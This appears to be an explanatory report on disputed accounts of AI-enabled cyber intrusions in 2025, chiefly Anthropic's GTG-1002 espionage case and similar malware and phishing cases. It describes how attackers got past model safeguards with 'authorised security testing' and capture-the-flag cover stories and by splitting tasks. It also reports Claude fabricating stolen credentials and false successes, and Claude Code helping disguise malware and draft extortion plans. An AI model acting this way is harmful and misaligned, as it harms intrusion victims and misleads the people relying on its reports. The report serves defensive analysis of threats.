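# Disputed accounts of AI-enabled cyber intrusions in 2025

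## What a threat report is and what each observer can see

During 2025, several AI developers and computer-security firms published accounts of real attacks in which intruders used AI systems. The best known, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes an espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 and estimates that Claude, the American company's AI model, did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Security specialists, officials and AI researchers have interpreted these accounts in opposing ways.

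Their disagreement continues an older one about testing. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress that for hacking this means giving a model the same tasks one might give a human (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Many people doubt that good results on these tests reveal much about attacks on real networks. The 2025 reports offered a different kind of evidence because they concerned actual victims. The question is whether that evidence is strong enough to persuade people whom the tests did not.

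### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose a group of spies wants a chemical company's research files. The first stage is choosing the company, which takes no technical work. The next is reconnaissance, in which the group lists everything the company has connected to the internet, such as its websites, mail servers and the login page staff use from home, and works out which software each runs. Scanners, programs that contact thousands of addresses and record the responses, do most of this.

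The group then looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in one of those systems that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. Code that uses such a flaw is called an exploit. Attackers like to test an exploit before relying on it, often by making the target machine send a message back to a computer they control.

The group then breaks in, for example by using an exploit or by phishing, which means sending an email that tricks an employee into opening a file or typing a password into a false page. The group now controls one machine, often an unimportant one, and may leave a backdoor there so that it can return.

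From that machine, the group looks for credentials, which are the usernames, passwords, digital keys and certificates that people and programs use to prove who they are. It tries each stolen credential on every system it can reach, and when one works, it logs in and starts searching again. Security specialists call this lateral movement. The work is repetitive and hard for defenders to spot. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that intruders may be stealthier when they use legitimate credentials and a system's built-in tools than when they install their own. Eventually the group reaches the research files and copies them out, which is called exfiltration. It then has to sort through what it copied, because most of what a company stores doesn't interest a spy.

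Companies also pay specialists to do all this to them, a service called penetration testing. The testers use many of the same scanners and password crackers as attackers, and much of that software is free. A request to scan a network or try a password may therefore be legitimate or malicious.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. Its *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise* has fourteen columns, called tactics, which run from reconnaissance to impact (damage to the victim's systems or data). Each tactic is an aim, such as gaining credentials, and its column lists the techniques for achieving that aim. Each technique has an identifying number. For instance, logging in with a stolen password is T1078, "Valid Accounts".

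Investigators can use ATT&CK's technique numbers to count and compare activity. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69 percent of the users had used Claude to develop malware and other tools, and only 6.5 percent for lateral movement. They also found that ATT&CK had an entry for obtaining AI tools but none for an AI system that links the stages of an attack without human involvement.

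### Agents, autonomy and uplift

An AI agent is a model run in a loop with software tools to carry out a series of actions, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to use one, for example to scan a certain address. The program runs the scan and returns the result as text, and the model chooses its next action based on that result. The loop continues until the model signals that the job is done or a person steps in. In the web announcement of its November report, Anthropic described agents as working with "only minimal, occasional human input".

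Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. It writes and runs code, and it can run a network scanner as it would any other program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects models to other tools. A developer wraps a tool in a small program, called an MCP server, that gives the model a description of the tool and the inputs it takes. Any AI system that supports the standard can then use the tool, whether it is a calendar, a web browser or a password cracker.

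Attackers who want an agent to handle more than one job build software around it that assigns tasks, tracks progress and calls tools. Anthropic calls this software a framework, and Guru and colleagues also call it scaffolding. Autonomy is how much of an operation the AI carries out without human direction or approval. One operator may read and approve every command, while another may name a target in the morning and return in the afternoon to approve the theft.

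Uplift means what attackers achieve with AI beyond what they would have achieved without it. Graham defined it similarly in his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift and autonomy can vary separately. An almost fully autonomous operation may show little uplift if a competent team with ordinary scripts would have stolen the same files in the same week. A beginner who asks a chatbot for an exploit and runs it by hand may have gained a great deal from a system with no autonomy. Uplift is also harder to establish than autonomy, because nobody can observe the attack that the same people would have run without AI.

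### Threat reports and indicators

A threat report is a published account, by a developer or a security firm, of malicious activity it has observed. Security firms issued such reports long before current AI models existed, partly to warn defenders and partly to show off their skill. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began its own series in February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in October 2025, puts the number of networks OpenAI had disrupted and reported at more than 40. OpenAI's case studies typically cover the actor, the behaviour, the model's outputs and the impact.

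Each firm uses its own labels for the groups it tracks. The group that the security firm Volexity calls UTA0388 overlaps with the one its competitor Proofpoint calls UNK_DropPitch. The GTG in GTG-1002 stands for Generative Threat Group. Analysts also grade their judgements as low, medium or high confidence, which conveys how sure they are rather than a measured error rate.

The publisher chooses which cases to include and how much evidence to print. Anthropic wrote that its September 2026 collection covered the most notable and novel activity it had found, not typical misuse, so readers cannot tell from it how common such attacks are. For outsiders, the most useful part of a report is usually the list of indicators of compromise, which are internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that others can use to look for the same attack in their own systems. NIST, the US standards agency,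 defines them in its glossary entry *Indicator of Compromise* as technical traces which suggest that an attack is imminent, under way or already past. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023) explains that a match can help defenders block the traffic, determine that an intrusion occurred or connect it with a known intruder.

Some publishers print their indicators, such as file fingerprints, and others pass them privately to partners, as OpenAI did in several of its October 2025 cases. A file fingerprint may confirm that a particular group was in the network, but it cannot show whether a person or a model was issuing the commands. An ATT&CK entry does not independently confirm a publisher's account either. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes GTG-1002 technique by technique, in wording close to Anthropic's own, and is best read as the company's account in ATT&CK's standard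 terms.

### Who sees what

The developer of a model sees what passes through the model. For each account, the developer has the sign-up details and the timestamped prompts and outputs. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), OpenAI traced one set of accounts to a likely origin in China, partly because the users wrote in Chinese and kept mainland business hours. It judged from the volume and variety of the prompts that people rather than an automated system were entering them. The same users were debugging code for a tool to monitor social media, but OpenAI could not tell whether, how or where anyone had deployed it. Eight months later, the company also could not verify what a Russian-speaking malware developer had done off its platform. Much of the code that developer obtained consisted of building blocks, which were harmless until assembled.

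The developer sees more when attackers use agents, because the result of each command goes back to the model as text. The developer's records therefore include whatever the commands returned from the victim's network. The model's own summaries are less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude had sometimes claimed to hold credentials that did not work, so the model's claims of successful theft need to be checked against other evidence. OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always rely on one AI model. A developer that estimates the AI's share of an operation therefore also has to estimate how much of the operation it could not see.

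The victim's logs record logins, connections and file transfers on its own machines, and the victim is in the best position to judge what the intruders took and what that was worth. It does not see the attackers' computers, which run the framework and send requests to the model. A login with a stolen password leaves much the same trace whether a person or an agent entered the password. Great speed is a hint that an agent was involved, though ordinary scripts have run at machine speed for decades.

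Victims' logs are also incomplete. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. It reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in the previous period. Mandiant attributes part of the rise to intruders who stay in edge devices, the equipment at the boundary of a network, which typically lacks standard monitoring.

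A security firm has to infer whether AI played a part from what attackers leave behind, such as malware, phishing emails and network traffic. Sometimes that is easy, as with QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that Google Threat Intelligence Group detected in 2025. It contains a prompt and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for more secrets.

More often, analysts infer AI use from style. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported with high confidence that criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw, because the attack script contained tutorial-like comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Google can search the records of its own model, Gemini, but it did not believe the criminals had used it, so its analysts relied on the script.

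The group UTA0388 sent phishing emails in the names of researchers at made-up organisations, and some of the messages were barely coherent. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Volexity assessed with medium confidence that the group had used automation, "LLM or otherwise", to write and send such messages, in some cases with little or no human oversight. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* called the evidence that the group used language models strong. The two assessments are compatible, since it is easier to show that a model helped with the emails than that nobody read them before they were sent.

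Style can mislead in both directions, because people also write fussy comments and attackers can remove signs of AI from a model's output. OpenAI found that one scam network had removed the em-dashes from its text, apparently because its members knew that internet users saw them as a sign of AI writing.

Observers learn more when they combine their records. In the case of UTA0388, Volexity had the emails and the malware. OpenAI had ChatGPT accounts whose users were drafting phishing messages and working on code that overlapped with that malware, and the email address behind at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Other matches are looser. OpenAI also banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with an espionage campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described. The language, working hours and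 themes fitted what specialists expect of North Korean operators. But OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malware in the Trellix campaign, and it said it could not make the attribution on its own.

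## The espionage campaign as Anthropic described it

Almost everything public about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which acknowledged in its report that it could see only the use of its own model. On 13 November 2025 the company published the 13-page report and a shorter web announcement. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave interviews to reporters, and Anthropic's Logan Graham testified at a House hearing on 17 December. These accounts agree in outline but differ in some details, and all their figures are Anthropic's own.

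### From the first attacks to publication

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham said this was within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. The company uses several automated systems to detect misuse, including classifiers trained to tell suspicious requests from ordinary ones and YARA rules, which security firms have long used to recognise malware by characteristic patterns. One of these systems raised an alert, and human investigators took over immediately.

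Over the next ten days the investigators worked out how large the operation was. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations where they thought it appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. They also used Claude extensively to go through the data.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham replied that the group had hidden the origin of its traffic behind a private network and had broken the attack into parts that looked harmless individually. His written statement added that the group had spread these parts across many accounts, each running its own instance of Claude, so an investigator looking at one account would have seen only a fragment of the attack.

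The group, which Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state, targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. The report mentions "a handful of successful intrusions" that investigators had validated, and Klein told reporters there were as many as four, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025). The attackers stole sensitive information in some of these. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by describing at least 30 breaches, but 30 is Anthropic's count of targets.

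Anthropic did not name the victims. It told The Wall Street Journal that the attackers had not broken into the US government, but it would not say whether they had tried. The November report lists major technology corporations and government agencies among the organisations the group broke into. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that the group had compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. The November report did not use the term "critical infrastructure".

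The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its web announcement, which had stated that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The corrected text describes thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

Anthropic called the campaign the first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were copying text out of chatbot conversations to build malware and phishing emails, and that after Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. He called the September operation "the most autonomous misuse we've seen".

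### What the attackers built

The operators had to build the framework before they attacked anyone. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system and took the most human work. Once it was built, an operator could enter a target and click a button to start it.

According to Anthropic, the framework was built around Claude Code. Claude divided an attack into technical tasks, such as checking for vulnerabilities or testing a password, and handed them to other instances of Claude, which the report calls sub-agents. The surrounding software tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and collected results from different sessions. It also adjusted later requests based on earlier results.

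The report doesn't clearly distinguish what Claude did from what the ordinary code around it did. One paragraph describes Claude as the "orchestration system" that divides the attack into smaller tasks, but in the next, Claude performs specific technical actions while separate "orchestration logic" keeps the operation moving.

The operators connected Claude to its tools through MCP servers, which let it run commands on remote machines, operate a web browser and analyse code. Most of the tools were standard open-source programs, including network scanners and password crackers. The group wrote its own code mainly to make them work together.

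Several attacks could run at the same time, with separate working records for each target. An attack could also stop and resume days later without an operator having to reconstruct what had happened.

### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, with Claude acting more independently as an attack went on. It rated Claude's role as minimal in the first phase, in which people chose the targets and entered them into the framework. The framework then prompted Claude to begin reconnaissance against several targets in parallel. To get Claude to take part, the operators presented the attack as defensive testing by a legitimate security firm and gave Claude small tasks that did not reveal their purpose.

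In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude listed each target's systems, examined how users logged in and noted possible weaknesses, while the framework ran several of these surveys at once. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that this took a fraction of the time a team of human hackers would have needed. Claude then sent the operator a summary. Klein said Claude did not go on to the next step until a person had reviewed the results.

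In practice the phases overlapped. In the report's main example of reconnaissance, the group had already entered the target's network, and Claude mapped it and picked out valuable systems such as databases. Against other targets, Claude catalogued hundreds of services.

In the third phase, Claude looked for a usable flaw in the systems it had listed, wrote exploit code for it and tested the code. The framework's connections to outside tools let Claude run these tests and read the responses. Claude then wrote up its findings, and a person read them and decided whether to go ahead. On this account, Claude had already tested the exploit when the person authorised the break-in.

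Phase four covered stolen credentials and lateral movement. After an operator gave permission, Claude collected credentials from the systems it had reached and tried them on others. It worked out which credentials opened which systems and how much access each one gave, and used this to map the victim's network. The web announcement describes the framework as using Claude for this work, but neither document describes the framework's role in more detail. The operators reviewed the credentials and decided whether Claude could enter particularly sensitive systems.

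Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. The operators directed Claude to search one technology company's databases, extract information, identify what was proprietary and sort it by intelligence value. Anthropic reported that this sorting needed no human analysis. In other intrusions, Claude took user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data without detailed instructions. At the end, a person approved what the group would take.

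Anthropic listed documentation as the last phase, but it took place during all the others. Claude kept structured files on the services it had found, the credentials and data it had collected, and the progress of each attack. These files helped the framework plan its next steps and let one operator take over from another. Anthropic called this work fully autonomous. It also found evidence that the group handed its access to additional teams for longer operations after the first intrusions had yielded the intelligence it wanted.

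### What people approved, and how long it took

Both the report and Graham's written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security list three decisions that the human operators kept for themselves. The operators had to approve the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorise the use of stolen credentials to move further into a network, and decide how much data to take and what to keep.

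People probably stepped in at other points too. Anthropic estimated in the announcement that each attack had "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points", and CyberScoop counted at least four human checks in the report's diagram of the attack. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that at these points the operators sometimes just instructed Claude to continue or stop, and sometimes questioned its results, as in "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?"

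The report gives two examples with times attached. It does not name the victim in either.

| Example | Claude's work | The operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a flaw | 1 to 4 hours. Surveys the target, identifies a flaw, writes and tests an exploit, and reports its findings. After approval, breaks in and surveys the internal network. | 2 to 10 minutes. Reviews the findings and recommendations and approves the exploitation. |
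| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours. Logs in with stolen credentials, maps the database, extracts account details, creates a backdoor account, downloads the results, sorts them by sensitivity and usefulness, and writes a summary. | 5 to 20 minutes. Reviews the findings and recommendations and approves the final choice of data. |

In the first example, Claude stops halfway and waits for permission to break in. In the second, the operator's approval comes only at the end of the list, after Claude has created the backdoor and downloaded the results. The final approval therefore seems to have been more about which data to keep than whether to copy it, which fits the report's description of it elsewhere as a decision about "scope and retention".

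Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent is an estimate for the whole campaign, not a calculation from these two examples. Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. Klein gave CyberScoop a similar number, but added that the attackers still needed the operator, which was why Anthropic had not called the operation "fully automatic or fully agentic".

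### The limits Anthropic reported

Claude's unreliability hindered the attackers. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude might report having entered an internal system when it had not.

Anthropic's accounts differ on how often Claude overstated or fabricated results. The full report says Claude "frequently" overstated its findings and "occasionally" fabricated data. The web announcement describes the invented credentials and false discoveries as occasional. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models "frequently hallucinated", meaning that they made up information, including false reports of success.

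All three versions say the errors hindered the group. The operators had to check every result Claude claimed, which Graham said limited the operation's effectiveness. Anthropic concluded that the problem "remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". Graham listed the need for human approval at certain points in the attack as a separate limitation.

Anthropic also reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and did little advanced exploit development. Graham said the campaign "did not produce fundamentally novel attack techniques". It applied known methods to many targets at once. Representative Andrew Ogles, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the incident was an early warning. Graham answered that models might become capable of new methods later, but that Anthropic had not seen any in this case.

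Anthropic argued that if attackers can get this far by coordinating software that anyone can download, the approach could spread quickly, and less experienced groups with fewer resources may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. In his written statement, Graham put more emphasis on who the attackers were, saying the campaign showed what a sophisticated and well-resourced group could get out of current models if it was willing to go to great lengths to deceive them.

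### How Anthropic responded

After the investigation, Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers and expanded its detection to cover the patterns it had seen. It also began prototyping systems to catch autonomous attacks early and worked on new ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. GTG-1002 had exploited the difficulty of detecting such operations, since checks on individual requests or accounts can miss an attack that is visible only when they are examined together.

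The company shared technical indicators from the attacks with partners, including other leading AI developers with which it has threat-sharing agreements, but did not publish them. "Within private circles, we are sharing," Klein told CyberScoop. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that other developers needed the information because their models could be misused in the same way. He suggested that the group had probably chosen Claude for its strength in coding and in working as an agent, and he expected many other models to be able to support such an attack soon.

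In the report, Anthropic also addressed why a company would keep releasing models that attackers can use in this way. It argued that the same abilities make Claude valuable to defenders, and gave its own investigators' use of the model as an example. It urged security teams to try AI for work such as detecting threats and responding to incidents, and urged developers to keep investing in safeguards.

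Anthropic has returned to the case twice in 2026. In June, Guru and colleagues scored the banned accounts in their study for risk on a scale from 0 to 100 that adds the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. GTG-1002 scored 100, yet it used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than some low-risk ones. The researchers concluded that the number of techniques could not explain why the group was so dangerous. They pointed instead to the framework, which let Claude link the stages of an attack and make decisions during it.

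By then Anthropic's most capable models also had safeguards that block prohibited activity, such as bulk data theft, as requests come in. Investigators had banned the GTG-1002 accounts only after the attacks were under way. The company also set up a programme that lets verified security professionals keep using its models for work that could serve either attackers or defenders.

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it had investigated since the November report, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the campaign's methods. Some did not need to build a framework as GTG-1002 had, because publicly available ones now provided much of the same structure.

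## Other AI-enabled attacks reported in 2025

In most other attacks that developers and security firms reported in 2025, AI played a smaller part than Claude did in GTG-1002. Some criminals and spies asked a chatbot for code or advice and did the rest themselves. Others wrote malware that queries a model while running. The attack most like GTG-1002 was an extortion campaign in which one criminal used Claude Code to work inside victims' networks.

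### Advice and code

The hacking cases in OpenAI's October 2025 report concern three groups of ChatGPT accounts, which the company banned. One group was used by a Russian-speaking malware developer who was working on a program to control other people's computers remotely and tools to steal passwords. Because ChatGPT refused plainly malicious requests, the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code. Some requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for automating chores such as generating passwords in bulk. The developer kept returning to the same code, which OpenAI associated with continuing development rather than casual testing. The models did not run any of the attack tools.

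OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given any of the three groups "novel offensive capabilities", judging by whether the same help was available from public sources. The groups may still have benefited. OpenAI concluded in *Cyber Operation* (2025), its page on the Chinese-language accounts, that the users wanted speed and fluency, meaning fewer language errors, quicker code for linking tools together and faster repairs when something failed. It rated them technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed the finer points of encrypting their malware's traffic but then used a single fixed key.

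Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a UK-based seller of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to the report, the seller, whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004, had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January, at prices from $400 to $1,200. Anthropic's investigators judged that the seller could not have written the encryption, or the features that hide the ransomware from security software, without Claude.

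Anthropic and OpenAI measured uplift from different baselines. Ransomware with these features existed long before, so GTG-5004 would probably have gained nothing "novel" by OpenAI's standard. Anthropic compared the seller's product with what the seller seemed able to make alone. The company inferred the seller's skill, and it did not report how many people bought the ransomware or whether anyone used it in an attack.

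The same report briefly describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam. Claude wrote scanning tools, helped with password cracking, analysed results and suggested how to move through networks. Anthropic found that Claude had helped with 12 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics, but described it throughout as an assistant to people who were already skilled, so help with nearly every stage of an attack doesn't imply much autonomy. The group appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural systems. Anthropic's analysts found the group through ad hoc searches for suspicious activity, which suggests that the company's routine checks had missed it.

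In a report of 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked user who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the user had already broken into. Gemini declined. The user then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition on practice systems, and got useful answers. After that, the user began many requests with the same claim. GTG-1002's operators gave Claude a similar cover story.

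An Iranian state-sponsored group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the campaign more widely.

### Phishing emails with little human checking

In its October report, Volexity said it suspected that UTA0388 had largely automated some of its phishing because the campaign was so strange. Some of the choices made no sense for a spy trying to win a target's trust. Infosecurity Magazine reported that single messages mixed English, Mandarin and German, and that the archives carrying the malware also held pornographic videos, meaningless text and Buddhist chants. The campaign was also fast, with up to 26 emails in three days, and unusually varied. According to The Hacker News, the group wrote in five languages under various invented identities, and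 Volexity found five versions of its malware that had first appeared between April and September 2025.

Volexity conceded that no single item proved the use of a language model and relied on the evidence as a whole. The pace is the weakest evidence, since one person with a few templates could send 26 emails in three days. The mismatched languages are harder to explain, because someone who had researched a target would be unlikely to write to them in the wrong language. A program that fills in names and topics without understanding the context might well make that mistake, but it need not be a language model.

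OpenAI's records show that people checked at least some of the drafts. The users asked ChatGPT for short, polite messages from invented academics, then asked it to adjust the tone or swap in regional terms, but they left implausible contact details in the signatures.

The users also looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, to draw up lists of targets from web pages and write content that would interest each target. OpenAI could not confirm whether they built such a system. If they did, the least coherent emails may have come from it, and OpenAI would have no record of those emails.

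Volexity did not know whether the campaign had worked and lacked the data to judge the group's use of language models a success, but it expected that so many tailored emails would give the attackers a good number of chances to succeed.

### Malware that queries a model while it runs

On 17 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, published an alert about malware it calls LAMEHUG, which gets its commands from a language model instead of carrying them with it, as malware normally does (CERT-UA, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software*, 2025). According to The Hacker News (2025), the team had received reports a week earlier of suspicious emails to government bodies. The attackers had sent the emails from a compromised account in the name of a ministry official.

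Opening the attachment started a program that contained requests in ordinary English. It sent these to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The model replied with Windows commands, which the program ran without checking them. The commands gathered details of the computer and copied the user's documents, and the program sent these to the attackers. According to Google, the user meanwhile saw what looked like an image generator.

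The evidence of AI use is much firmer here than for UTA0388, because the requests and the model's name are in the program itself. But people had fixed in advance which folders to search and what to copy, which left few choices to the model, and a short conventional script could have done the same job. The main benefit to the attackers was probably concealment, since antivirus software cannot look for commands that aren't in the file.

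SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement from CERT-UA's parent agency in Ukraine, links the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services. The agency described what the program is designed to collect but not what it took from anyone. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks the program as PROMPTSTEAL, also named APT28 and said the attack was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an ATT&CK entry, describes the program as the first known malware to build AI directly into its workflow.

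Google's November report listed four more malware families alongside PROMPTSTEAL. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, uses Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. One version was meant to rewrite itself every hour. Google's analysts found that its author had switched off the function for installing the new code and had limited the number of calls to Gemini. They judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not break into a victim's device or network. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

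The report opened by claiming that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" but were deploying new kinds of malware in active operations. Its table of the five families supports a narrower version of that claim. Google marked three of them as seen in operations: PROMPTSTEAL, the credential stealer QUIETVAULT and FRUITSHELL. FRUITSHELL contains text meant to mislead AI-based security software that examines it, but does not use a model to attack anyone. The other two used a model during real attacks, in both cases to find files or information.

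Google added, however, that this kind of malware was "still nascent". Elsewhere in the report, it described a suspected Chinese group's use of Gemini as improving productivity rather than providing new capabilities. In its February 2026 report on the last quarter of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group again described productivity gains in reconnaissance, phishing and malware development.

### PromptLock, a test that looked like an incident

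PromptLock, one of the entries in Google's table, came from a laboratory at New York University, not from criminals. Its discoverers did not know this for several days.

On 27 August 2025, the Slovak security firm ESET (2025) announced the discovery of the first AI-powered ransomware. ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus programs to check. He could read the prompts inside it and see that it used gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, but he could not tell who had written it or why. One clue was that the payment address in a prompt reportedly belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, and a criminal would be unlikely to send him the ransom.

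Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, who built the prototype, had meanwhile described it in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). They wanted to show that a language model could complete a ransomware attack without a human operator. Their program prompts the model to write code for one small task, runs the code, and has the model check the result and correct it if necessary. By repeating these steps, the program surveys the computer, picks out sensitive files, chooses whether to encrypt, steal or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found.

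The researchers got past the model's safeguards just by wording each task as a legitimate request and never showing the model the whole plan, though it still refused some requests to steal or destroy files. GTG-1002's operators relied on the same weakness in Claude.

The prototype carried out only the end of an attack autonomously. The researchers assumed that the attacker was already on the machine and could reach the model from it. They left out breaking in, gaining higher privileges, avoiding security software, spreading to other networks and negotiating the ransom, which account for much of the difficulty of an intrusion.

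They tested the program in settings that represented a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Md Raz, the paper's lead author, told CyberScoop that they uploaded it to VirusTotal near the end of testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*).

Accounts differ on how badly ESET misjudged PromptLock. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* describes security analysts mistaking it for real malware. CyberScoop wrote that ESET had claimed to find it "in the wild", meaning in actual use, and Raz also said it had been presented that way. But ESET wrote in its blog post that it had not seen PromptLock used in any attack and took it for a proof of concept or unfinished work. Cherepanov said in ESET's interview with him that the program posed no serious threat as it stood.

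In its announcement, ESET nevertheless called PromptLock a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate and described the threat it represented as "very real". A reader who saw only the headline could easily have concluded that criminals were already using it.

NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* dates the correction to two days after the announcement, but ESET's public update is dated 3 September. The company added that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is true if "case" means a program rather than an attack. The OECD's AI incident monitor, in *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), classed the episode as a hazard because nobody had used the program maliciously or suffered harm. Two months after ESET's update, Google's table called PromptLock an experimental proof of concept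 but did not mention the university.

Analysts can learn how a program works from a file on VirusTotal, but not whether anyone has used it in an attack. ESET could therefore be certain of the AI's role in PromptLock and still be wrong about what kind of people had made it.

Raz and Cherepanov also disagreed about how hard such a program would be to catch. Raz stressed that the model writes different code every time, and said that the upload had escaped all the major antivirus products. Cherepanov, asked a similar question, said that the program requesting the code stays the same, so good security software can block it. He is probably right about this prototype, although attackers can disguise the fixed part too.

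### GTG-2002 and Claude Code

GTG-2002 is Anthropic's label for a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Unlike PromptLock, these attacks had real victims. Anthropic counted at least 17 government, healthcare, emergency services and religious organisations in a single month. The company called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and let a model write it.

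The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which it reads in every session. In the file, the criminal described the work as authorised security testing under support contracts, and set out preferred methods and how to rank targets. Claude Code then scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the points where staff connect to a company network from outside, for known weaknesses. Inside the networks, it helped the criminal by finding important servers and collecting credentials. When security software detected malware that Claude Code had written, Claude Code suggested other ways to disguise it.

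Claude did more after the theft than in most of the year's other cases. It sorted the stolen records, which included medical and financial data and papers from a defence contractor. It studied the victims' finances to propose a ransom and wrote a separate threatening note for each organisation. For some victims it drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one place, but writes elsewhere that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

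Anthropic's account is less clear about who was in charge. OODA Loop quoted Jacob Klein as telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". According to the report, Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. But the report describes the break-ins in terms of "real-time assistance" and guidance, which sounds more like a person working with a very capable helper. Anthropic did not estimate Claude's share of the work, though it later did so for GTG-1002, and it did not list the decisions the criminal made.

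The report includes a simulated session summary in which the user had disabled confirmations, presumably the prompts that ask for approval before Claude Code runs a command. If that is typical, Claude was running many commands without anyone approving each one. The ransom notes and instruction file that Anthropic published are also simulated, so outsiders cannot treat any of these documents as a record of what happened.

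The number of victims is also uncertain, because Anthropic wrote that the operation had "potentially" affected the 17. It named none of them and did not say whether anyone had paid. It banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical indicators with key partners, but did not publish any indicators for this case.

The table sets out the main cases in rough order of how much the AI did.

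| Case | Reporter | Type of evidence | Role of the AI | Role of people | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian- and Korean-language ChatGPT accounts | OpenAI | Prompts and outputs | Wrote pieces of code and phishing text | Assembled and used them | Use outside ChatGPT unverified |
| GTG-5004 | Anthropic | Use of Claude, forum adverts | Wrote most of the ransomware | Directed and sold it | On sale; buyers and victims not reported |
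| Vietnam campaign | Anthropic | Use of Claude | Adviser and programmer | Ran the campaign | Apparent breaches of telecoms and government systems |
| UTA0388 | Volexity, OpenAI | Emails and malware; ChatGPT records | Wrote emails, may have sent some | Edited some drafts; other checks unclear | Success unknown |
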